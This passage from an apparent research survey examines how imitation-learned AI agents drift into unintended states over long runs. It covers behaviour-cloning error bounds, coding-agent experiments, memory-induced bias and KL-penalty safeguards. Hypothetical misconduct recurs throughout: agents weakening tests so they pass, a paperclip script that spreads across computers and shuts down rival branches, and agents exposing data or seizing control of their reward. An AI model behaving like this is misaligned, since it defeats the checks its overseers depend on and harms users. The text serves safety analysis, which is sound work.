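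A coding agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it learned from recordings of skilled programmers but sometimes edits the wrong file because that file looks slightly more relevant than the right one. The tests then fail for a reason that rarely came up in the recordings, so the agent's next edit is less reliable. The mistaken edit also stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. Each of these actions is typical for the agent, and they look wrong only when compared with the expert's. No reward or search selected these actions, so imperfect copying alone can take an agent to states that its training would almost never have produced.

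### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how expensive this can get, and Ross and colleagues restate the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the copy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the *expert* meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

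If a copy has a chance $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of slipping at each of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, and each slip affects only the step on which it happens, the copy makes about one mistake per run. The total is much higher if the copy never recovers from its first slip and gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has slipped by step $t$ is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is close to $\varepsilon t$ while $\varepsilon t$ is small. Summing over the run gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ mistakes while $\varepsilon T$ is small. The total grows with the square of $T$ because a longer run has more chances to slip and more steps left to get wrong after a slip. For 100 steps the exact sum is 4.9 mistakes, and for 1,000 steps it is 368, about 75 times as many.

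The bound allows 1,000 mistakes, one at every step of the run. This can happen because $\varepsilon$ is an average. A copy that is always wrong in the expert's first situation and always right in the other 999 has an error rate of 0.001, but it leaves the expert's path at once and never reaches the situations it learned to handle. Ross and Bagnell gave an example that reaches the limit, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions. In an example by Kääriäinen, where a second mistake can cancel the first, the same settings give about 284 mistakes.

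### Asking the expert about the copy's own situations

The natural remedy is to train the copy on the situations that it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
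4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds with about one lap of data each, the kart trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track. A kart trained with an earlier method, which mixed the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, early copies got stuck against obstacles, and later copies learned from the expert's answers how to get away.

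With DAgger the extra cost can fall from order $\varepsilon T^2$ to order $\varepsilon T$:

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u T \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert driver can bring the kart back to its usual line within a few steps, $u$ might be 5, and the extra cost of a 1,000-step run with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is at most 5 instead of 1,000. If even the expert can't recover from a wrong action, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

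The two bounds also use $\varepsilon$ differently. In the DAgger bound, it is the error rate in the copy's own situations, which may be messier than the expert's and harder to learn. The full theorem adds a small constant, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The expert must be available in every round and know what to do in situations it would never have entered.

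### When longer runs cost nothing extra

The quadratic bound was long the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that it depends heavily on how the copy is scored in training. They analysed the log loss, which is also used to train language models. For each action the expert took, the loss is the copy's surprise, $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the copy gave that action. Over a run, these surprises add up to the surprise of the whole sequence of actions, so minimizing them fits the copy to the expert's complete runs.

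The argument is simplest for an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. Imagine that the expert and the copy start from the same place and that the environment treats them identically. Until their first disagreement they are in exactly the same situations. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run is therefore the same whether the expert or the copy is in control, and covariate shift does not enter into it. If they never disagree, the copy earns what the expert earns. If they do, it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a run can bring. Foster and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

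$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{copy}) \le 8R \, \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now expected reward, $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network could represent. The run length $T$ does not appear.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who start from the share of wrong *steps*, whereas Foster and colleagues limit the share of *runs* that contain any wrong step. Every run of 1,000 steps may contain a mistake even if only one step in a thousand is wrong. But if only one run in a thousand contains a mistake, the copy loses at most a thousandth of the total reward on average, however badly that run goes.

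The result depends on several assumptions. The network must be able to represent the expert exactly. It must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the number of possible policies grows with the length of the run, so the result depends on $T$ again through $|\Pi|$. The total reward must also stay fixed as runs get longer. A coding task that ends in a single pass or fail meets this condition, but if every step can earn a reward, the loss grows in proportion to $T$. An expert that acts partly at random is harder to copy, and if every step can also earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with $T^2$. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of querying the expert, including DAgger, does better for every class of policies.

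Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Copies of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player lost no more reward in long runs than in short ones. The exception was a small language task, closing a series of brackets in the right order, where the loss grew with length. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex network.

Two later papers relax assumptions that language-model training often violates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) considers a network that cannot represent the expert, as when a small model copies a large one. For any training objective in the style of next-token prediction, the ratio of the network's error to that of the best policy it could have learned must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence in the worst case. Other methods could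 in principle avoid this growth, though they may need far more computation.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered demonstrations that contain random errors. A network can still learn to match the error-prone demonstrator, but the goal is usually to match how well the demonstrator would do without the errors. If each action has a 1% chance of being an error, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps contains no errors. They proved that the number of recordings needed to reach this goal grows exponentially with run length, at the same rate as error-free runs become rarer. If the copy can instead query the demonstrator about situations it reaches itself, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially, even though the answers contain the same kind of errors. They tested this by training a model to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher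 that was wrong 20% of the time, and their on-policy method clearly beat plain cloning.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A copy can match an expert's token exactly, but it almost never matches a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that a copy can come extremely close to the expert's action everywhere and still differ from it in practically every situation. In that case, $\varepsilon$ in the earlier bounds would be 1, and the bounds would guarantee nothing.

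Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which a copy's error after $T$ steps of running is at least about $1.05^T$ times its error on the expert's recordings, up to a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and more than 17,000 after 200. The error grows this way even though disturbances in the environment die out quickly if nobody does anything.

The proof resembles a case with two vehicles, each with its own skilled driver. Each driver's corrections keep their own vehicle steady but would make the other swerve increasingly. The recordings don't show which vehicle the copy will drive, so a copy that fits them closely will destabilize one of the two, with each step multiplying the previous error. This result covers only simple copies, which respond smoothly to the present state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues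 also prove that if disturbances can grow by themselves, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

Roboticists have ways to limit this drift. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that in environments where small errors die out on their own, it is enough for the copy to plan several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state in between. In less stable environments, roboticists can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers. Neither method requires going back to the expert repeatedly. Many robot controllers also round each movement to one of a finite set of tokens. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that the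 rounding error grows only polynomially with run length, provided that disturbances die out and the policy is smooth enough.

The exponential result is therefore a serious problem for robots but does not carry over directly to an agent that writes commands. The different growth rates come mostly from different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with run length $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A known rate of wrong steps in the expert's situations | Extra cost up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |
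| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | The expert labels the copy's situations, and one wrong action costs at most $u$ | Extra cost up to about $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Log loss, a network that can represent the expert, shared parameters, fixed total reward | None |
| Rohatgi and Block | A network that cannot represent the expert | Error ratio grows in proportion to $T$ |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Demonstrations with random errors | Recordings needed grow exponentially, expert queries polynomially |
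| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, a simple copy, an unknown environment | Error grows by at least about 5% per step, up to a ceiling |

### Lost reward and states visited

Most of these results are about how much reward an agent loses, whereas the pessimist claim is about which states it reaches. A high score on one particular reward is weak evidence about the states the agent passed through. For example, an agent that breaks a computer's software, reinstalls everything and then passes the tests gets the same reward as one that never broke anything.

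A bound that holds for every reward is more informative, because one can choose a reward that counts the steps spent in a given kind of state. Ross and Bagnell's bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. If each step on a half-broken machine has cost 1 and every other step has cost 0, the copy spends at most $T^2\varepsilon$ more steps on half-broken machines than the expert does. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that limit is 1,000 steps, the length of the entire run, so the bound excludes nothing.

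The trajectory-level argument of Foster and colleagues is much stronger. If the copy and a predictable expert disagree in at most 1% of runs, the share of runs in which the copy enters any given kind of state is at most one percentage point higher than the expert's. This limits the absolute increase, not the relative one, so a state that the expert reaches once in a million runs could still become 10,000 times as likely. The guarantee also applies only to runs of the recorded length in the recorded environment.

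DAgger teaches the copy what the expert would do in the states the copy reaches, but it doesn't bring the copy back to the expert's usual states. The trained Mario player may still end up against obstacles that the expert would have jumped. An agent can therefore have a low loss under DAgger and still visit many states that appear in no expert demonstration.

### Measurements on coding agents

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured covariate shift in language-model agents that fix software bugs. The expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on its recorded runs. Lauffer and colleagues generated 50 runs per model on ten problems. At every turn, a separate network converted the full history into an embedding, a list of 4,096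 numbers that is similar for similar texts. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to groups of ten embeddings from the same turn and calculated the Fréchet distance between student and expert, which increases as the centres and spreads of the two distributions move further apart.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing steadily. The distance between random groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so the growth is not just ordinary variation among long runs. But ten points are very few for a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. The history also contains everything the agent has written, so an early difference remains at turn 60 even if the agent recovered long before. The measurement shows that students increasingly work from histories unlike the expert's, but not that each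 turn makes matters worse.

To reduce the shift, Lauffer and colleagues let a student begin each run and handed control to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without success, and the expert then found and fixed it. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this improved the success rate by 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one, relative to training on complete expert runs. The larger model solved 23 more problems when trained on a mixture of 961 corrected and 961 complete expert runs than when trained on 2,000 complete runs.

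The correction seems to matter more than the student's own data. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger model on its own successful runs, without an expert, it performed much worse. When they used corrected runs but also trained on the student's part of each run, the success rate was 31.8% instead of 40%, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. A run can pass the tests and still contain bad habits, such as reading the same files repeatedly, and training on it reinforces those habits.

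Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, chance decided whether the student or a stronger teacher acted, and the teacher's share shrank as training went on. Whoever acted, the teacher also supplied its own preferred action as the training target. Success rates on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems were as follows:

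| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning of teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student makes complete runs by itself and the teacher scores its tokens. Li and colleagues argue that the mixture does better because a weak student working alone often goes so far wrong that the teacher's scores are not very useful. We can't conclude much about reinforcement learning in general from their result, since they trained on only 293 problems.

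Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the smaller student and the teacher, averaged over the tokens of the student's own runs. With plain cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style mixture, it stayed close to 0.10. This is the per-step divergence in the chain rule, with the teacher as the base policy, so it adds up over a run. At 0.10 nats per token, the total reaches 13.8 nats after about 138 tokens, which is enough in principle to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Much of the divergence may be harmless differences in wording, but the mixture's reduction of about a fifth still leaves the student very far from any guarantee that it visits only the teacher's states.

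### How far correction closes the gap

Optimists can reply that few current agents are pure copies. Developers also train agents on the agents' own runs, and an agent that sees a failed test can fix its mistake. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and, once off track, gets back with probability 0.1 per step. It then spends about 1% of its time off track, which averages about ten steps in a run of 1,000 and 100 steps in a run of 10,000. The number of steps off track grows only in proportion to the length of the run, as in the DAgger bound with $u = 10$. Without recovery, the agent would spend an average of about 368 of the 1,000 steps off track.

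The reply is strongest where mistakes are visible and easy to undo. A software project with good tests and a complete record of earlier versions is close to ideal, and both coding experiments took place in such projects. The reply is much weaker for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because it can't fully reverse those actions. The reply also depends on the agent noticing the error. A wrong edit that no test catches can stay in the project while everything built on it looks fine.

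Training on corrections doesn't reliably teach recovery either. Lauffer and colleagues examined the larger model's unsolved runs that ended without a submitted fix. About half were stuck in a loop, whether the model had trained only on complete expert runs (50%) or on an equal mix of expert and corrected runs (52%). In the experiment by Li and colleagues, loops accounted for 31% of such runs after cloning, 23% after DAgger-style training and 44% after on-policy distillation. Both teams used a language model to classify the failures.

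The evidence also comes from fairly short runs. Lauffer and colleagues describe tasks of up to 80 turns, while a single request to a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls. In longer runs, even rare permanent mistakes matter. If one slip in a hundred in the calculation above can't be undone, the agent has almost a 10% chance of going permanently off track in 10,000 steps, however well it recovers from the other 99.

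On-policy training with an expert is also limited by the need for an expert. Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both had a stronger model that could act well where the student could not. A developer training the strongest available agent has no such model, and people may be too slow or not skilled enough to label the situations the agent reaches. Reinforcement learning can be used instead, because it trains the agent on its own states and needs only a score. This removes much of the covariate shift in the environments and run lengths that training covers, but it pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward instead of towards an expert's example.

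## What tools, files and memory add to a single step

Training an agent on its own runs covers only the environments that developers set up, but an agent changes its environment as it works. If it writes a file, installs a program or saves a note, the result remains and can change what the next ordinary action does. In the README task, the command that failed at step 7 worked at step 9 because the agent had installed a package in between.

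### What earlier actions leave behind

The policy chooses each action based on the history $h_t$, which contains only what the agent has seen. The action's effect depends on the full state of the computer, including files that earlier tasks or other people left there. Emptying the temporary folder is routine on most machines, but it destroys a week of results if an earlier session stored them there. An action can therefore be typical given everything the agent has seen and still have a very unusual effect.

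Some effects also continue without further action by the agent. A single tool call can start a script that changes thousands of files, or schedule a job that runs every night after the agent has finished. The horizon $T$ is the number of choices the agent makes, which may be far smaller than the number of changes that follow.

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, which mostly helps them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent without notes that relearns the folder layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the project on Friday. With notes, it avoids repeating that fix.

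But a note can also affect unrelated actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios in which an agent chooses the settings of a professional tool after reading a few notes about the user's private life. In one, the notes mention that the user skims novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. When the notes revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift, an average of 38% to 83% of the important settings moved to a worse value, depending on the model. With equally detailed notes that revealed no such trait, the figure was 5% to 12%.

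These scenarios are a deliberate worst case, because a program refined each one over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues then replaced the notes with others that showed the same trait but shared no wording with the task. The effect kept 85% of its size in one model and 41% in another. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings of the vulnerable kind. They tested 50 of the flagged tools and induced the effect in 42. In one case, an agent made a private code repository public even though health-privacy law covered its contents. An agent that reads the same notes in every session can become biased in this way without further training.

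An agent's notes can also change in meaning as it rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After summarizing its notes several times, the agent has recorded that the user loves very spicy food, and it suggests wings with one of the world's hottest peppers. This resembles the drift caused by imperfect copying, except that the agent is copying its own notes. The paper proposes regularly comparing the notes with an original record that the agent can't alter.

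### A configuration nobody planned

Suppose a coding agent handles three requests on the same computer:

1. On Monday, the user wants to show colleagues a preview of some documentation. The agent starts a small web server, which lets anyone on the office network open the files in the project folder.
2. On Tuesday, the user asks for a change to the customer database. The agent first saves a backup in the project folder, as a careful programmer might.
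3. On Wednesday, a colleague who works from home can't open the preview. The agent changes a network setting so that the server accepts connections from outside the office.

Anyone on the internet can now download the customer database. Nobody asked for this, and a reviewer who saw any one command alongside the request that prompted it would probably have approved it, because the harm comes from the combination, as in Taylor's two-round example.

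Human programmers make this kind of mistake too, so even a perfect imitator of them would sometimes make it. But a person who started a server on Monday may well remember it on Tuesday. An agent that begins each session with a fresh prompt has no information about the server unless it saved a note or checks which programs are running. And if every training run began on a clean machine, training never included a machine with leftovers from earlier tasks.

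An environment that persists across tasks is enough to produce the accident in this example, without any copying errors, rewards or searches. But the environment doesn't push the agent towards any particular outcome, and most of what agents leave behind is probably clutter.

### A fixed network that can run any program

In theory, a network with enough memory can run any computer program, even if the network never changes. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved this for an existing language model by making it operate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Some Turing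 machines are *universal*, which means they can run any program that is suitably encoded on the tape. Schuurmans used one with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always answers the same prompt in the same way can't do this alone, because it can only be in a finite number of situations. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory, which works as follows:

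1. A small control program fetches the current instruction from memory. The instruction is a prompt that contains some worked examples and the rule for one state.
2. The control program inserts the symbol under the head into the prompt.
3. The model answers with a line that means, for example, "write 0, move right, go to state B".
4. The control program makes these changes in memory and starts again, until an answer tells it to halt.

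The control program can do little more than match simple text patterns and add or subtract, so it isn't the source of the computing power. Only 29 different prompts can ever occur, because one of the 15 states ignores the symbol. Schuurmans gave all 29 to Google's Flan-U-PaLM, set to always choose the most likely token, and every answer was correct. If the memory matches the tape before a step and the model answers correctly, the memory still matches the tape afterwards, so the simulation is exact for programs of any length.

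*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) later showed that the external memory is unnecessary, because the text itself can serve as memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long text and writes one or two new ones at the end, and then the reading window moves forward by one symbol. This makes the unread text a queue. Such systems, called Lag systems, have been known to be universal since 1963. Schuurmans and colleagues derived one with 2,027 rules from the same Turing machine and found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The method is extremely slow. With 1,000 symbols in the queue, moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the left takes 2,000 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes almost a billion.

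### Why reachable does not mean likely

Universality shows that a chain of steps can achieve a lot even if each step is simple. The 29 prompts also show that the pessimists' third premise holds in an artificial case. The model gets the same few prompts and gives the same few answers whether the program on the tape calculates a tax bill or breaks a cipher, so nobody could tell from a single step which one the program is doing.

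But the proofs don't show how probable any of this is. Someone has to put the program on the tape and find prompts that work. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour "brittle", could not get it to handle if-then-else rules reliably, and failed with some other models. The proofs also assume that the model always chooses the most likely token. With ordinary sampling and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, the chance of running a million steps without an error is about 4 in $10^{44}$.

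Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed that even networks with random weights are computationally universal. They left each random network unchanged and trained a separate translator to encode every symbol as an input for which the network would produce the correct output. For networks above a certain size, this worked for all 1,857 rules of a more compact Lag system. Without the translator, an untrained network produces gibberish. Because such a network is universal too, universality can't be evidence about what a trained agent tends to do.

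Lewandowski and colleagues suggest studying *programmability* instead, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces a given computation. They argue that training improves it, since people can program a trained model in plain English. Programmability is more relevant to the pessimist claim than universality is, because when ordinary text can easily direct a model, starting an unusual computation takes less deliberate effort and could perhaps happen by accident more often. An agent that can run commands is trivially universal anyway, since it can write a program and execute it.

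### The paperclip script

Veedrac's story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is about how an unusual computation could start without anyone intending it. The main character has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human. It has no goals and no memory, and one pass through the network is worth about ten seconds of human thought. The character needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends buying them online. When the character asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that does the following:

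1. Query the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, query the model again for code that carries it out.
3. Run the code.

To give this answer, the model only needs to have learned that language models can turn simple ideas into working code. It doesn't need a hidden wish to become an agent. It has no information about how to call itself, so it makes up a plausible command.

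The character decides not to run the script, but Veedrac imagines what could have happened. The script might have crashed, or it might have ordered far too many paperclips. In the worst case, one of the calls returns a suggestion to include the time remaining in later calls, which means rewriting the script. The rewritten scripts produce more scripts, which spread to other computers and multiply. Eventually one branch starts keeping its results in a database, coordinates its work better than the others and shuts them down. The scripts have become an optimizer that searches for ways to get paperclips, but the network they call is still the same text predictor. Millidge's postscript allows for this possibility, in which the search happens outside the network.

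Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers. A model that is good enough at general tasks will find powerful options, including building an agent. If the character forbids the model to call itself, the model recommends calling a different one.

The first part of the story is plausible, and people soon built such loops on purpose, with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini listing AutoGPT and BabyAGI as early examples. But the script contains a goal and a loop that tries out ways to reach it, so it is more than a series of ordinary steps that happen to combine badly. The worst ending also involves selection, because the best-coordinated branch eliminates its rivals. The code also has to survive a great many errors, and Veedrac admits it might not. The story is therefore good support for the idea that a sensible-looking answer can start a search, but weaker support for the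 idea that sensible steps lead somewhere dangerous without a search.

### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Yudkowsky argued more generally that a system of aligned parts need not have aligned output. He was criticizing a plan by Christiano in which many copies of a weak but well-behaved assistant each work on a small part of a hard problem, and a new network learns to reproduce the group's answers. Developers then repeat the process with the new network to get increasingly capable assistants. Yudkowsky objected that the plan therefore needs some further assumption to be safe.

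Yudkowsky compared this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle argued that neither the person nor the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it even if the person doesn't, which would mean we can't infer that a whole lacks understanding because its parts do. He argues that we also can't safely infer that a whole is good because its parts are. The person in the room may have excellent intentions but can't even influence which dish the room orders from a Chinese menu. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because the person doesn't know which symbols to change.

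Schuurmans, for example, built a Turing machine in which the model receives one rule and a single 0 or 1 at each step. Developers may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it never receives a request that it could recognize as dangerous.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but said the plan didn't depend on such a guarantee. Christiano thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures, not merely from combining parts, so the aim was to build weak agents without harmful pressures and combine them without adding any. Christiano later acknowledged that a group could develop such pressures by itself, for example if some patterns of behaviour spread among its members more successfully than others.

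The counterexample shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but Yudkowsky needs more than that to show that a chain of steps is likely to be dangerous. A Turing machine run by kind people is harmless if the program on its tape is harmless. Yudkowsky also argued that small agents can't understand the pieces of very hard work, such as inventing new mathematics, and that a group that did such work would in effect be running a more capable system that none of its members could judge. Christiano thought hard work might be divided up safely, and hoped that experiments would settle the disagreement.

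Christiano's reply depends on harmful pressures being absent, which is a demanding condition for current agents. Reward training is an optimization pressure, and so is running an agent many times and keeping the best result. The reply also covers only systems that pursue a wrong aim, so it doesn't cover the exposed customer database, which is harmful even though nothing was optimizing for it.

### What steers the chain

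A deployed agent has a task instruction, which usually stays in the prompt at every step, and it gets feedback from its tools. The instruction and the feedback can steer a chain of steps even if the network's weights don't change and nobody selects among runs.

Suppose an agent tries one fix after another until a test passes. Each attempt has a 2% chance of repairing the fault and a 1% chance of weakening the test so that it passes anyway. The agent keeps going after the other 97% of attempts because the test still fails, so a third of all runs end with a weakened test, even though only one attempt in a hundred weakens it.

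An agent can find a working plan in far fewer attempts if it gets feedback after each stage. If a plan has six stages and the agent gets each one right in 1% of attempts, writing the whole plan at once would succeed about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. If a tool shows whether each stage worked, and the agent keeps what works, it needs only about 600 attempts on average. In this way, typical actions can add up to a strategy that was never demonstrated, without reward training at the time or a search inside the network.

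This only works if progress is visible at each stage, the policy proposes the right next action reasonably often, and failed attempts don't ruin what the agent has already achieved. Yudkowsky made a related point by contrasting AlphaGo with a network that keeps revising its own output. AlphaGo could improve by searching because the rules of Go determine who has won, but the network has only its own evaluation of whether its output is getting better. A coding agent with good tests is closer to AlphaGo, while an agent that writes a business plan may not get useful feedback for years.

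The task instruction guides an agent less reliably than tests do. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), agents often choose actions that make sense locally but lead away from the overall goal, and storing the goal explicitly reduces the problem. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that over long sessions, agents systematically fail to follow guidance even after the program has put it back into the prompt. If that is right, an instruction alone may not keep a long run directed at its goal. Drifting from the goal makes an agent less likely to carry out an elaborate plan by accident, but more likely to reach a state nobody intended.

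### Agents with readable goals and plans

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent's reliance on stored text as a major advantage for safety. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) populated with language-model agents. The program stores each agent's observations as sentences, and the model uses the most important ones to write a plan for the next day. One agent started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for their votes.

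Some researchers argue that language agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, partly because a developer can state the goal in English. In an earlier experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot instead learned to turn the red brick upside down. A language model has already learned that this isn't stacking. It has also learned that keys are only useful for opening chests, whereas some reward-trained agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. People can also read a language agent's plan and stop the agent if necessary.

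The network inside the agent might still have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the network that it is controlling an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs. To carry out a long-term plan, the network would have to store it in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control at about 10%, given human-level general AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from this estimate and reduce it to 0.05% and 1.9% in two worked examples. The results differ only because the examples turn phrases such as "very substantially" into different numbers. Kirk-Giannini later emphasized that the argument is about loss of control, not people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

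One of these assumptions no longer holds for many agents, because the tool list and earlier results in Bolin's loop give the model plenty of evidence that it is controlling an agent.

Predicting an agent from its notes is also harder than the argument suggests. In the scenario of Dabas and colleagues, anyone could read that the user skims novels, but few reviewers would expect this to affect a check on a product catalogue. If *Nautilus Compass* is right, an agent may also ignore a note that a reviewer is relying on. Outsiders can also attack the underlying model, which worried Christiano. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's online essay noted that their design resembles Christiano's plan but that they don't discuss such attacks.

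*Large Language Model Safety* (2024) concludes that language agents have a *higher* risk of pursuing the wrong goal, because they act over long periods and on outside systems. Both conclusions could be right, because the survey compares language agents with language models that only write text, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Readable records would help most with accidents like the exposed database, if someone reads them together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a second, trusted model could grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. A grader that saw only Wednesday's plan would probably approve it. It would also need the records from Monday and Tuesday, or a list of the files the server was about to make public.

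## How little an imitated policy constrains behaviour in new situations

Reviewers can catch a bad plan in an agent's records only after the agent has written it. Developers also try to prevent bad plans by keeping the agent close to a model of human behaviour while they train it with rewards. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell) shows that this safeguard can fail in situations that the recorded human behaviour never covered.

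### Why developers penalize divergence

Rewards rarely capture exactly what developers want, as with the robot that learned to turn its brick upside down. Better optimization makes the problem worse, because it finds more behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. The four researchers worry most about a very capable agent that takes control of whatever determines its reward.

A common countermeasure is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the agent's KL divergence from a base policy, usually the language model before reward training. KL divergence suits this purpose because it is infinite if the agent ever does something the base policy never does.

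Other measures of distance do worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on this distance would let an agent do something in 1% of runs that the base policy would never do. The four also prove that under such a limit, only the actions that are best according to the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

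### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In practice, the base policy is an imperfect copy, and a small divergence from a copy can go with an enormous divergence from the person. The four give a two-line counterexample. Let $\mu$ be a trusted person who never takes a certain action. Let the imitator $\beta$ and the agent $\pi$ both take it with probability $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1. Then

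$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = 0, \qquad D(\mu \,\|\, \beta) = \ln \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/2} \le \varepsilon, \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \infty$$

Suppose a person would never delete the only backup, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but still deletes the backup in one case out of a hundred.

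Imitators are usually trained with the log loss, which reduces $D(\mu \,\|\, \beta)$, the divergence between the person's policy $\mu$ and the imitator $\beta$. But this loss hardly increases if the imitator gives a little probability to actions the person would never take. An agent trained on reward can then learn to take those actions regularly. If the imitator has a 1% chance of deleting the backup at a given step, an agent that always deletes it there diverges from the imitator by only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

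### The theorem

The four researchers' main result concerns an ideal imitator. It starts with every computer program that could describe how people choose their actions, and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler programs start with more weight. After each recorded action, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program had assigned to the action. Its prediction, written $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

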